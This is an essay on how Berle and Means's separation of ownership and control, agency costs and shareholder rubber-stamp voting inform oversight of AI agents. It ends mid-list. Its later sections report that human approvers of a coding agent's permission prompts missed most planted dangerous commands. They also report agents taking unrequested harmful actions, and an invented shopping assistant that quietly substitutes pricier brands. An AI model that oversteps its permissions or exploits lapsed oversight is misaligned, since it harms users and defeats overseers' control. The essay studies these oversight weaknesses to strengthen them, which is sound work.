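# Separation of ownership and control as a precedent for inattentive AI principals

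## Shareholders, managers and people who stop watching their AI

Ownership and control are separated when the people who own a company do not direct it. The classic account, Berle and Means's *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), described large American companies whose many small shareholders no longer controlled them and mostly approved what the managers proposed. People who delegate work to AI systems can drift into a similar position. They keep the right to instruct the system, check its work and withdraw its permissions, but they may stop using these rights long before anyone takes them away.

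A principal is a person or group on whose behalf an agent acts, and the agent can be a person or a thing. Shareholders are principals, and a company's managers are their agents. An AI principal is a single user, an organisation or a public whose agent is an AI system.

### How a listed company and its votes work

A company divides its ownership into shares, and the public can buy and sell a listed company's shares on a stock exchange. Each share gives its holder a claim to part of any profit the company pays out and, usually, one vote. The shareholders elect a board of directors, normally at an annual meeting. The board appoints the chief executive and the other senior executives, who run the business from day to day.

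Shareholders elect the board but decide little else. They must approve some large changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter, the company's founding document. In the United States they also vote on the choice of outside auditor, cast a non-binding vote on executives' pay and can, within limits, put their own proposals on the ballot. The board and the executives decide prices, products, hiring and the size of the dividend. Shareholders who dislike those decisions can vote against the directors, sue in a narrow range of cases, or sell their shares.

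Few small shareholders travel to the meeting, and most of those who vote do so by proxy, an authorisation for someone else to cast their votes. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) described a shareholder's three options in an election, which were to abstain, to attend and vote in person, or to sign a proxy in favour of a committee chosen by the management. Attending was pointless for anyone without a very large block of shares, because the vote would count for little or nothing. Other shareholders could either not vote or give their votes to people they had no part in choosing. Because the management picked the committee and the committee elected the directors, the management could "virtually dictate their own successors". The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select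 the next Pope.

Proxy forms have improved since then. Shareholders can now mark a choice on each item, and a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2021 requires the form for a contested election to list both sides' candidates. But the board still nominates its own candidates, and at most companies in most years nobody runs against them.

### What Berle and Means saw

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited* (Bratton, 2020) traces the book to a research grant. Berle, a lawyer, came to Columbia Law School in 1927 with money to study corporations, on the condition that he work with an economist. He chose Means, a graduate student and a friend from army officer training, who supplied the statistics. Berle later called him a research assistant, though he agreed to give him co-authorship and a third of the royalties.

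The statistics showed dispersed ownership, meaning that shares were spread over so many holders that none had enough to direct the company. The Pennsylvania Railroad was the extreme case. Means used the findings of a House of Representatives committee that had traced the real owners behind the brokers' names on the railroad's register. At the end of 1929 the largest holder, an employees' savings association, had 0.34 per cent of the shares, and the twenty largest together had 2.7 per cent. No director or officer held as much as 0.1 per cent. So no owner had enough shares to dominate the company, and the people who ran it owned almost none of it. Means called this management control, and by his count it described 44 per cent of the 200 largest companies.

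Berle and Means compared the investor in such a company with the independent craftsman who, a century earlier, had entered a factory and given up control of his labour for a wage. The investor had likewise given up control of his property and become "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

Means distinguished ownership, control and management, which everyday speech runs together, and the distinction between control and management matters for AI. Ownership is having an interest in an enterprise, control is having power over it, and management is acting on it. When a child inherits a business, the child has the interest and the guardian has the power. Someone can own a business without doing anything, but can hardly manage it that way. Means thought that, for practical purposes, control lies with whoever can actually select the board. This could be a family, a large minority shareholder,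 a bank to which the company owes money, or the managers themselves.

An owner can delegate work without losing control. A sole owner who hires a manager and can dismiss him at any time has given up management but kept control. The shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad had given up both, and no single decision by them marked when this happened.

The historians Lipartito and Morii argue in *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History* that later readers overlooked this distinction, and that economists came to treat the book as a complaint about salaried managers who neglect the owners' profits. In Lipartito and Morii's reading, Berle and Means worried far more about an inside group, often made up of larger shareholders, that used its control to move wealth from the other owners to itself. They also find that shares were less dispersed than the book's best-known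 examples suggest. AT&T, the telephone company, had some 7,000 shareholders in 1900 and well over 400,000 by 1932, but only ten companies in the country had more than 100,000. In 78 per cent of the largest companies, the twenty biggest holders together still owned at least a tenth of the stock.

This weakens the book as a description of the typical company around 1930. It does less damage to the argument about control, since a compact group with a tenth of the votes can govern a company because the other holders are small, scattered and inactive. Berle and Means gave two answers to the question of what such holders are still owed. One is based on trusteeship and the other on duties to the community, and the two are hard to reconcile.

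Between 1905 and 1907 the financier Clarence Mackay bought about five per cent of AT&T, four times as much as the next largest owner held, and asked for a seat on the board. The president refused, saying that directors should serve all stockholders and represent none in particular. He was able to refuse because the directors voted the 36 per cent of the stock held in the company's treasury and collected proxies as well. Lipartito and Morii add that Mackay owned a telegraph company and wanted to connect it with AT&T, so the board had reasons other than its own comfort to keep him out.

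### Agency costs

Economists later gave the price of delegation a general form. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and hands over some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Preventing this entirely is generally impossible without cost. The principal's loss from delegating, which they call agency costs, is the sum of:

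- the cost of watching, which covers inspection and also budgets, pay schemes and operating rules that keep the agent in bounds;
- the cost of the agent's guarantees, which is what the agent spends on assuring the principal that it will do no harm, or will pay for the harm it does;
- the loss that remains, because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would have served the principal best.

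Suppose a landlord lives abroad and hires a letting agent. Each year she pays £300 for inspection reports, the agent pays £100 for insurance in her favour, and the flat stands empty a little longer than it would if she managed it herself, which costs her £400. Her agency costs total £800. If she cancels the reports and the flat's extra empty weeks cost her another £200, she is £100 better off. If the agent instead starts letting the flat cheaply to his friends and she loses another £2,000, she is £1,700 worse off. Without the reports, she may never learn which happened.

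Inattention can therefore benefit a principal when it saves more in monitoring costs than it adds in losses from the agent's conduct. Jensen and Meckling stress that the agency problem is general, and they find it in universities, government bureaus and unions, and even in co-authoring their own paper. The paper opens with Adam Smith's 1776 remark that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners in a private firm. Berle and Means add inattentive shareholders to Smith's careless directors, so neither side is watching closely.

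### AI systems that act for someone

An AI agent acts for its user, whereas a chatbot gives an answer and leaves the user to act on it. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) describes agents that receive an open-ended goal, plan how to reach it and carry out the plan with tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, under limited human oversight. OpenAI's Operator, an early example released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by clicking and typing in a browser.

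Under American common law, as Kolt quotes it, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents. An AI system acts on the user's behalf, but it is doubtful that software can consent, and lawyers have argued since at least the early 1990s over whether the law could treat it as a person. The economic problem exists either way. Even if an AI system has no interests of its own, its choices can depart from the user's because it misreads an instruction or because a default setting suits the developer's business better than the customer's.

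Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, whether and how often it must report or ask for consent, whether it may pass work to other agents, and who is liable if someone is harmed. Company law answers similar questions for managers through its rules on accounts, reserved decisions and directors' duties, but most people who switch on an AI agent have settled none of them.

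How attention then lapses depends on the kind of principal. The following three cases are invented.

A user lets an AI assistant place his weekly grocery order. For the first month, he checks every basket and removes some items. The baskets are good, so he starts approving them from the notification without opening them, and by spring he has set the assistant to order without asking. This standing instruction authorizes future orders until he withdraws it. When the assistant starts replacing missing items with more expensive brands, nothing prompts him to look again.

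In an organisation, a procedure can hide the lapse. Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI system to match supplier invoices with deliveries and prepare the payments, and a clerk must sign off each batch. When a batch has forty invoices, she opens most of them. When it has six hundred, she opens only those the system has flagged. Her manager assumes from her signature that she has checked the whole batch, but she has relied on the system to check the unflagged invoices. Her signature on those invoices is a rubber stamp, because she approves them without a review that could have led her to refuse.

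A public can stop watching its AI. Suppose a city adopts an AI system to rank requests for road repairs. The council holds a consultation and promises a yearly report. Residents write in during the first year, but in the third year nobody does, although the supplier has updated the system twice. Officials instructed the system on the residents' behalf, and someone whose street has dropped down the ranking may not know that a ranking exists.

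Of the three, the public looks most like the shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad, who were numerous and had a small stake each. The grocery shopper looks least like them, because he has the whole stake and could switch the assistant off this evening. In Means's terms, he stays in control as long as he would notice a reason to do so. If people like him still stop watching, dispersed ownership cannot be the explanation, and a remedy that brings scattered owners together will not help them.

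### What a precedent can settle

The company is a useful precedent because its owners have long been inattentive, and lawmakers, investors and managers have tried a range of remedies. The record can show which arrangements worked and under which conditions, but not that they will work where those conditions are missing. For example, Mackay's move on AT&T depended on votes that anyone with money could buy. Residents cannot sell their votes on road repairs, and the grocery shopper has no fellow owners to buy out.

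Agency problems are in some ways plainly harder to manage with AI than with corporate managers. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at great speed and scale. In other ways the problems may be easier to manage, because a developer can test an AI system on the same task a thousand times before anyone relies on it, whereas nobody can rerun a manager's year under different instructions. The corporate precedent is also disputed. Bratton reports that a group of prominent economists at a 1982 conference held that the separation of ownership and control was no longer a problem, if it ever had been.

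Anyone arranging oversight for inattentive principals does best to start by finding out who can actually instruct, replace or stop the agent, whatever the documents say. The next step is to test whether the principal could ever refuse approval. If not, the next questions are why the principal is inattentive, because a person who lacks time needs different help from one who expects others to do the checking, and then how much harm the inattention does, because some does little and is best left alone. Only then does it make sense to choose a remedy. The candidates from company life are a board that watches on the owners' behalf, compulsory reports and audits, paid advisers and standing instructions, room for challengers who can force a change, and incentives and duties that bind the agent itself. Each should be judged on its record in companies, and then on whether the conditions behind that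 record hold for a single user, an organisation or a public.

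## How to find out who controls a company

A company's share register shows who may vote and its charter shows what they may vote on, but neither shows who makes the decisions. Means worked out a procedure for finding that person or group, and he and Berle used it in their 1932 book. Scholars have since repeated the book's count of companies under each type of control many times. Their totals differ widely because they examined different companies and set different thresholds for control.

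### The count of 1932

Means started with the 200 largest American companies outside banking and insurance at the end of 1929. They were 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies, and together they owned nearly half of all corporate wealth outside finance. His test of control was the power to select the board. He asked who held that power in each company and sorted the answers into five kinds.

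| Kind of control | What gives someone control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete ownership | One person, family or small group owns 80 per cent or more | 6% | 4% |
| Majority | The same, with more than half but less than 80 per cent | 5% | 2% |
| Legal device | An arrangement that turns a small investment into a majority of the votes | 21% | 22% |
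| Minority | A holding of less than half, large enough to attract other holders' proxies | 23% | 14% |
| Management | No holding is large enough, so the managers choose the board | 44% | 58% |

The remaining 1 per cent were in receivership, which means that a court had appointed someone to run an insolvent business.

The most common legal device among the largest companies was the pyramid. Someone who owns 51 per cent of company A, which owns 51 per cent of B, which owns 51 per cent of C, controls a majority of the votes at every level but has only about 13 per cent of the money in C. The Van Sweringen brothers used a longer chain to control eight railroads with assets of over $2 billion by investing less than $20 million. Other companies issued shares without votes. At the car maker Dodge Brothers, four-fifths of the common stock carried no vote for directors, so an investment bank could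 control a $130 million business with less than $2.25 million.

Minority control has no legal guarantee. John D. Rockefeller Jr., with his family and charities, held 14.5 per cent of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana and had been in substantial control for years when he asked the chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and would not let him use the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller wrote to the other shareholders at considerable expense, hired eminent lawyers and won the election of March 1929 with 59 per cent of all the votes, so holders of roughly another 45 per cent must have backed him. Means thought the case probably marked the border between minority control and management control. He wondered whether a man with less money and prestige could have kept control with 15 per cent.

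He normally counted a compact group as being in control if its holding was above roughly 20 per cent. Where the largest holding lay between 5 and 20 per cent, he usually recorded joint control by the holder and the management, and in the final tally he counted half the company under each heading. He knew of no dominant holding above 5 per cent in any company that he put under management control.

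He also traced control through chains of shareholders. If a railroad's dominant shareholder was another railroad controlled by its managers, he classified both as management-controlled. Counting such cases, he found that managers controlled 62 per cent of the railroads.

Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies and pieced together the rest. For United States Rubber, he relied on press reports that the Du Pont family had bought an important interest, on a figure of 14 per cent for its votes, and on the arrival of a Du Pont director as the new president. He classed the company under minority control, although the holding was well below his own 20 per cent threshold. For some doubtful companies he used what he called general "street knowledge". Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, found that only 21 companies met the 20 per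 cent test for management control outright. For the others in that class, either Means presumed that the managers were in charge or the main shareholder was itself under management control. Cheffins and Bank cite Leech's 1987 re-examination, among others, for the view that the evidence was less clear-cut than the book's conclusion.

### What happens when the line moves

The ownership threshold can change how a company is classified. If a founder's daughter owns 15 per cent of the shares and nobody else owns as much as 1 per cent, the company is under management control by default with a 20 per cent threshold, but under minority control with a 10 per cent threshold. Means would probably have called it joint control and counted it as half a company in each class.

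The power of a shareholder with 15 per cent of the votes depends on whether the other shareholders vote, and how. If there are 100 votes and everyone votes, she needs 36 of the other 85 for a majority, or about 42 per cent. If only half of the small holders vote, she needs about a third of the votes they cast. But the managers send out the proxy forms, and at that turnout she loses if more than about two-thirds of the small holders who vote sign in the managers' favour. A fixed ownership cut-off cannot distinguish these situations because it considers only the size of the largest holding.

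Cheffins and Bank report a 2005 study by Gadhoum, Lang and Young of 3,607 American public companies. Of these, 72 per cent had no shareholder with 20 per cent or more, but only 40 per cent had none with 10 per cent or more. Lowering the cutoff for control from 20 to 10 per cent changes the classification of almost a third of the companies.

### The recounts

In 1940 the Temporary National Economic Committee, which Congress and the President set up to investigate economic power, published a count based on the 20 largest holdings in each company. Robert Larner in 1966 and Jean-Marie Chevalier in 1969 made new counts with different cut-offs. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer compared countries in 1999, and Clifford Holderness's *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States* followed in 2009. The table gives the American results as Cheffins and Bank report them, except for the first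 row, which comes from Means.

| Count and year of data | Companies | Holding that counted as control | Companies with no controlling owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means, 1929 | 200 largest non-financial | About 20% | 44% |
| Temporary National Economic Committee, 1938 | 200 largest non-financial | No fixed line | 31% |
| Larner, 1963 | 200 largest non-financial | 10% | 85% |
| Chevalier, 1965 | 200 largest manufacturers | 5%, with a seat on the board | 40% |
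| La Porta and others, 1995 | 20 largest | 10% | 80% |
| Gadhoum and others, 1996 | 3,607 public companies | 10% | 40% |
| Holderness, 1995 | 375 chosen at random | 5% | 4% |

The committee found a centre of control in more than two-thirds of the companies, which appears to refute Berle and Means, but the economist Robert Gordon reached a different conclusion from the same data in 1945. He removed 24 companies that other corporations owned or leased, which left 176. The committee had found a dominant group in 118 of them, but in 60 of those the group held less than 30 per cent, and in 33 of the 60 two or more families or corporations shared the holding. Gordon concluded that small, compact groups controlled probably less than a third of the 176 through their own shares. The dispute was about whether several families who each own some of the shares can be treated as one owner, which no share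 register can settle.

Larner and Chevalier studied companies only two years apart, but Larner classed 85 per cent as management-controlled and Chevalier 40 per cent. Larner's list included railroads and utilities, whose shares were widely spread, and Chevalier's did not. Chevalier attributed the difference to the cut-off, the smallest shareholding counted as control. Cheffins and Bank regard 5 per cent as the lowest realistic cut-off, because a smaller stake is unlikely to decide a vote. They suspect that most of the studies that found widespread owner control would have found the opposite with a cut-off of 10 per cent.

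In 1974 the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin used such discrepancies to argue that the separation of ownership and control might be a "pseudofact", something widely accepted but never established. He suspected that wealthy owners were still involved in corporate decisions despite the formal separation. He also objected to the method, in a passage Lipartito and Morii quote, because Berle and Means had assumed without demonstrating that managers control a company once no holder reaches the minimum. The objection is sound. A search for large holdings can show that no large shareholder is in control, but showing that the managers have taken over requires evidence that they choose the board, and preferably that they win when somebody opposes them.

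Leslie Hannah disputed the standard history in 2007, arguing that in 1900 ownership was most separated from control in London, while New York was a place of "persistent personal capitalism". He based this partly on the small number of companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, which he put at 123. Cheffins and Bank answer that the exchange was selective about what it listed. Counting the unlisted shares that brokers traded there raises the number to 296, and counting the other American exchanges raises it to 682. They also cite a sample of 40 large companies from 1900 in which only five had a majority owner, none of them a railroad. They accept that the separation of ownership and control was by no means the norm at that date, but they dispute that America was a stronghold of family owners.

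La Porta and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 largest American companies had no shareholder with at least 10 per cent. Among medium-sized American companies, half had no shareholder with at least 10 per cent, and nine in ten had none with at least 20 per cent. Dispersed ownership is less common outside the United States and Britain. Lipartito and Morii put the share of widely held firms worldwide at about 36 per cent.

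Holderness's figures are the hardest to reconcile with the rest. In his random sample, 96 per cent of companies had a holder with at least 5 per cent, and the largest block averaged 26 per cent. One reason is that he included many small companies, where ownership is more concentrated. But Marco Becht, working from the full list of companies on the New York Stock Exchange, found that 49 per cent had no 5 per cent holder. Cheffins and Bank concede that Holderness, who read the filings one company at a time, may have had better data than researchers who bought theirs from commercial suppliers. They counter with a 2004 calculation by the index firm Standard & Poor's, which looked for strategic blocks above 10 per cent, meaning those held by insiders, governments or other companies. It found them in 21 per cent of the 500 large companies in its main index, 30 per cent of its medium-sized companies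 and 36 per cent of its small ones.

The dispute about small listed companies is unresolved. Most recounts since the 1960s have found that the majority of the very largest companies have no dominant owner. Cheffins and Bank defend this claim, but add that ownership and control have never separated completely in American companies.

### When fund managers hold the votes

Most of these counts treat the shareholder as the person whose money is at stake, which is now often wrong. A saver pays into a pension or mutual fund, the fund buys the shares, and the fund's manager casts the votes. Cheffins and Bank calculate that American mutual funds, pension funds and insurance companies owned 18 per cent of corporate shares in 1970 and 47 per cent in 2008. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are American firms best known for index funds, which buy the shares on a published list. They are now among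 the largest shareholders in most big American companies.

The 1932 procedure works badly for such a company. Suppose three fund managers hold 8, 7 and 4 per cent and nobody else holds more than 1 per cent. With a 20 per cent threshold, the company counts as controlled by its own managers. With a 5 per cent threshold, it has two large owners who might be in control, although both may routinely vote for the board's candidates. Together the three fund managers have 19 per cent of the votes, more than Rockefeller had, and could probably decide a close election. But they seldom put up their own candidates, for reasons to do with what monitoring the company costs them and what it would earn them.

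In 1968 a congressional committee reported that the trust departments of 49 large banks, which invest clients' money, held big stakes across American industry. In nearly a third of the 650 companies it examined, one of those banks held 5 per cent or more of the shares. David Kotz later classed 52 of the 200 largest non-financial companies as controlled by banks. Few scholars were persuaded, because the banks mostly voted with the managers and sold their shares when they were dissatisfied. Clients could also sue a bank that used their shares to serve its own lending business. Cheffins and Bank conclude that the banks never seriously reduced the managers' control.

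Zeitlin objected that the lack of a large shareholder does not prove that the managers control a company. A large holding does not prove that its holder is in control either. When a fund holds the shares, the saver bears the gains and losses, the fund manager has the vote, and the company's managers run the business and, if nobody opposes them, choose the board. Tracing control upwards, as Means did, still helps, provided the search continues past the shareholder named on the register.

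### The same test for an AI deployment

An AI system has no board, so the test needs other powers to look for. The ones that do the work of electing directors are:

- choosing the system, including which version runs;
- instructing it, which includes setting its limits and permissions;
- stopping it, for one task or altogether;
- replacing it with another system or with people.

For each power, it helps to ask both who has the right to use it and who uses it in practice. Langlois (2026) explains why both matter in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*. He distinguishes ownership, a legal right that includes making any decisions the contracts did not foresee, from control in practice. Following the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, he argues that managers should not have the legal right because they already have so much control in practice. By the same reasoning, an AI principal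 should keep the right to stop or replace a system even if it rarely uses that right.

In an invented case, an insurer pays a developer for an AI assistant that handles household claims. The assistant settles claims under £500 by itself and drafts decisions on larger ones for a claims handler, who is its everyday user.

The insurer's claims director chose the assistant from three bids, but the contract allows the developer to change the underlying model on thirty days' notice, and the insurer accepts the change by not objecting. The developer has done this twice, and nobody at the insurer compared the new version with the old one. The developer therefore chose the system that now settles claims.

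The developer, the insurer and the handler all give the assistant instructions. The developer has built in rules that the insurer cannot see or override. The insurer sets the £500 limit and lists the claims that a person must always decide. The handler types requests about single claims and cannot change the limit. The handler gives by far the most instructions, but judging control by that count would be as misleading as taking a busy branch manager for the owner of the firm. The insurer's settings are fifteen months old and the manager who wrote them has left, but his successor could lower the limit this afternoon and the assistant would apply the new limit to the next claim.

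The handler can pause a claim and does so a few times a week. The contract allows the insurer to suspend the whole service, and one administrator has the access to do it. But a suspension would be hard in practice, because the insurer has moved the staff who used to settle small claims to other work, and hundreds of customers would be left waiting for money. The insurer has never suspended the service. The developer can cut it off for non-payment without anyone's help.

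As for replacement, the contract renews every year unless the insurer gives ninety days' notice, and only the developer's software can read the claim histories. When the directors discuss renewal, they work from a performance summary that the assistant compiles, which puts them in nearly the same position as shareholders who sign the management's proxy form.

In Means's terms, the insurer has the interest because it pays for wrong decisions, and the handler does part of the managing. Control is joint, because the insurer still controls the limits and the developer has most of the control over versions and renewal. This conclusion depends on a cut-off, as it did in 1932. An auditor who counts only powers used in the past year would record that the insurer has lost control of its own settings, while one who allows two years would record that it has kept control. It is better to record when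 someone last used each power than to record only the conclusion.

A date alone doesn't show whether the insurer has lost a power or just not used it. The developer may be choosing the versions only because nobody has objected, and might withdraw a change if somebody did. In companies, this question usually stays open until there is a fight like the one at Standard Oil of Indiana, and such fights are rare and expensive. An insurer can find out more cheaply. It can refuse one model change, or switch the assistant off for a day in a quiet week, and record whose agreement it needed, how long the change took and how many claims went unpaid. If it then keeps a few trained claims staff and a copy of its records that another supplier could read, it can use its power to stop and replace the assistant without changing the contract.

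## How to tell a real approval from a rubber stamp

The insurer with the claims assistant had thirty days to refuse each new model version, and it let two through without comparing either with the version it replaced. Both may have been improvements, but neither a good outcome nor a long run of approvals proves that anyone did more than rubber-stamp the changes.

### What an approval rate leaves out

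Suppose a reviewer approves 97 of every 100 proposals. That figure depends on three others: the share of proposals that are bad (b), the share of the bad ones she refuses (c), and the share of the good ones she refuses by mistake (f). Written as fractions, they combine like this:

approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − c)

A reviewer's approval rate alone doesn't show whether she is reviewing carefully. If 3 proposals in 100 are bad and she refuses exactly those, the rate is 97 per cent. If 22 in 100 are bad and she refuses only 3 of them, the rate is still 97 per cent, but 19 bad proposals go through. She could also reach 97 per cent by reading nothing and refusing 3 in 100 at random, however many are bad.

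Telling a real approval from a rubber stamp requires the catch rate, c, which is the share of bad proposals the reviewer refuses. The rate of mistaken refusals matters too, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100 per cent and is no use. A reviewer is checking only if she refuses bad proposals more often than good ones.

Catch rates are hard to observe because in ordinary work nobody marks the bad proposals in advance. With company votes, an outsider has to infer the catch rate from proposals that there is other reason to think were poor. With AI systems, a tester can plant bad proposals and count how many the approver catches.

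### How shareholders vote

Many shareholders do not vote. Broadridge's *ProxyPulse* covers American shares held through brokers and banks, for which Broadridge handles the voting. Between January and June 2025, when most companies held their annual meetings, individuals held 29 per cent of these shares and voted 28 per cent of their holdings, the lowest level in nine years. Institutions such as pension and mutual funds voted 76.6 per cent of theirs, down from 83 per cent in 2021, which Broadridge attributes mainly to smaller institutions voting less at small companies. On these figures, individuals cast about 13 per cent of the votes.

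*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that individuals owned 6 billion more shares in 2026 than a year earlier and voted 2 billion more. The increase in shares voted was about a third of the increase in shares owned, so their turnout probably rose only slightly above 28 per cent. Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* reports an average quorum of 84 per cent. This is much higher because a quorum is the proportion of shares present or represented at a meeting, which can include shares that a broker votes on routine business without hearing from the owner.

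When shareholders vote, they nearly always approve. *2025 U.S. Governance Post-Season Review* (Desis, Lomax and Mayberry) reports median support for directors of 97.8 per cent in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 of the largest American listed companies. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) reports average support of just over 95 per cent in the first half of 2026. A minority of unpopular directors pulls the average below the median. Broadridge's average for 2025, which includes companies outside the index, was 91.8 per cent.

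Shareholder votes on executives' pay, known as say-on-pay, give similar results. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* reports average support of 92 per cent in 2026, and Marchis-Mouren and Lapore found that only 19 of 2,179 such votes failed. Broadridge found that in 2025 individuals backed pay with 82.7 per cent of the shares they voted, compared with 88.5 per cent for institutions. Individuals vote less than institutions but are somewhat more likely to oppose pay when they do vote.

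### Elections with nothing to refuse

Shareholders have little power to reject nominees in an uncontested director election. Under plurality voting, the default rule in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the nominees with the most votes win. If the board nominates ten people for ten seats, each needs only one vote. A shareholder who thinks badly of a nominee can withhold her vote but has no other candidate to vote for.

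Many companies have moved to majority voting, under which a director who gets less than half of the votes normally has to offer to resign, and the rest of the board usually decides whether to accept. In the first half of 2026, 50 directors in the Russell 3000 fell below half, but the vote alone did not remove them or choose their successors. Average support of 95 per cent in such elections is weak evidence of approval.

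A high approval rate is not evidence that nobody is checking, either. Desis and colleagues broke down the 2025 votes by the number of company boards on which a director sat. Median support was about 98 per cent for directors with up to three boards, 89.7 per cent for those with five and 70.6 per cent for the very few with six or more, who still usually won. A director on six boards probably has too little time for any of them, so real checking would produce roughly this pattern, but it would also appear if many votes simply followed an adviser's rule about board seats.

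Shareholders have more choice when someone runs against the board. Challengers are often activist investors, who buy a stake to press for changes in the company. Since August 2022, a rule putting both sides' candidates on one ballot has let shareholders pick individual directors from either list. Axios' *Activists' Pyrrhic victory on proxy voting rules* (2024) put the activists' success rate at only 11 per cent in the American contests that had gone to a vote by early July 2024.

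Most disputes end before a vote. Diligent, which sells governance software, counted 85 board seats that activists won in the United States in the first half of 2026, 84 through settlements and one through a vote, according to Governance Intelligence. The data firm Boardroom Alpha lists four contested elections in 2026, with challengers winning at two companies, WEX and Ingles, so the two counts do not quite agree. A board that gives up a seat without a vote presumably thinks it might lose if shareholders voted. Shareholders' willingness to refuse can therefore change a company without appearing in any voting figure, and the few contests that reach a ballot are unrepresentative.

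Shareholders can refuse to back a director even when there is no rival candidate, if someone organises them. In January 2026, John Gottwald, whose family founded the manufacturer Tredegar, published a letter calling on the company to sell both its remaining businesses and leave the stock market. He held 19.6 per cent of the shares. Two directors then received 32 and 35 per cent of the vote, and Gottwald's own shares can account for only part of the opposition.

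An approval can also come mostly from people on the proposer's side. Cooley examined proposals since 2024 to move a company's legal home from Delaware to Nevada or Texas, and 88 per cent of them passed. Nearly 70 per cent of the 26 companies had a controlling shareholder or a large block of insiders' votes. Assuming that insiders voted all their shares in favour, Cooley estimated that the other shareholders' support averaged 43 per cent, and only 30 per cent at companies with a controlling owner. Likewise, if most approvals of an AI system's work come from a second AI agent or the team that built the system, those approvals should not be counted.

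### What users of a coding agent approve

The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before running many of these commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that users approve 97 per cent of these permission prompts. That figure excludes users who have told the agent not to ask again.

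Anthropic infers from the 97 per cent approval rate that many users click through by reflex. The inference may be right, but the rate alone does not support it. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The company's second figure is more useful. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they refuse permission prompts, so they do not accept whatever the agent puts in front of them. A plan describes the work as a whole and comes up only occasionally, whereas a developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, each about one technical step. The comparison does not give a catch rate, however, because plans may be wrong more often than single commands, and a user who rejects a plan may only want a different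 version of something acceptable.

### The dangerous command

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

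Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused a dangerous command. An automated check that Anthropic offers in place of the prompts blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

With so many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way. The design raises larger doubts:

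- Anthropic sells the product, paid for the study and used the result to justify changing the product's default setting.
- The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted file would have cost them nothing. Developers may take more care with their own code.
- They knew they were under evaluation, which would tend to make them more careful than usual.
- Testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent.
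- Each tester saw a single dangerous command. The result fits a group in which everybody catches about one in seven, and it fits equally well a group in which one person in seven reads every prompt and the others read none.

Given these doubts, the true catch rate on real projects could be higher or lower. A replication by researchers with no stake in the product would tell us more than a larger sample. Still, most of the testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and refusals would have to be several times more common in real work before the prompts could count as a reliable safeguard.

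In May and June 2026, Anthropic also re-examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting records from a live database. An AI model did the grading, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how often people catch harmful actions. But it suggests that harmful actions also get past people who are working on their own projects.

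### A thousand prompts

The table shows the expected results for reviewers with different catch rates. It assumes that they review 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, and never refuse a safe one.

| Catch rate | Dangerous prompts refused | Dangerous prompts approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 0.5 | 9.5 | 99.95% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.4 | 8.6 | 99.9% |
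| 89% (automated check) | 8.9 | 1.1 | 99.1% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |

The reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands lets through about eight times as many as the one who catches 89 per cent, yet their approval rates are less than one percentage point apart. A manager who saw only those rates would hardly notice the difference. A few mistaken refusals would hide it altogether, since thirty would lower either reviewer's approval rate by three points.

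Even catching 89 per cent of dangerous commands may not be enough. If each of the ten has an 11 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one does. That may be tolerable when the worst outcome is an hour's lost work. If one command could wipe the only copy of a company's records, the company also needs a backup or a limit on what the agent can touch.

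### Planting bad proposals

Anthropic's experiment can serve as a model for anyone who depends on other people's approvals. The wholesaler's clerk, who opens only the invoices that the system has flagged, can show how it would work. To find out what her signature covers, her manager could proceed as follows:

1. Write some invoices that she ought to refuse, such as a second bill for the same delivery or a bill for goods that never came. A colleague who knows the work checks that each one is clearly wrong and that the clerk has the documents to see it.
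2. Mix them into real batches at random points, some with a flag and some without.
3. Make sure that approval has no effect. Someone in the payments team removes the planted invoices before any money moves.
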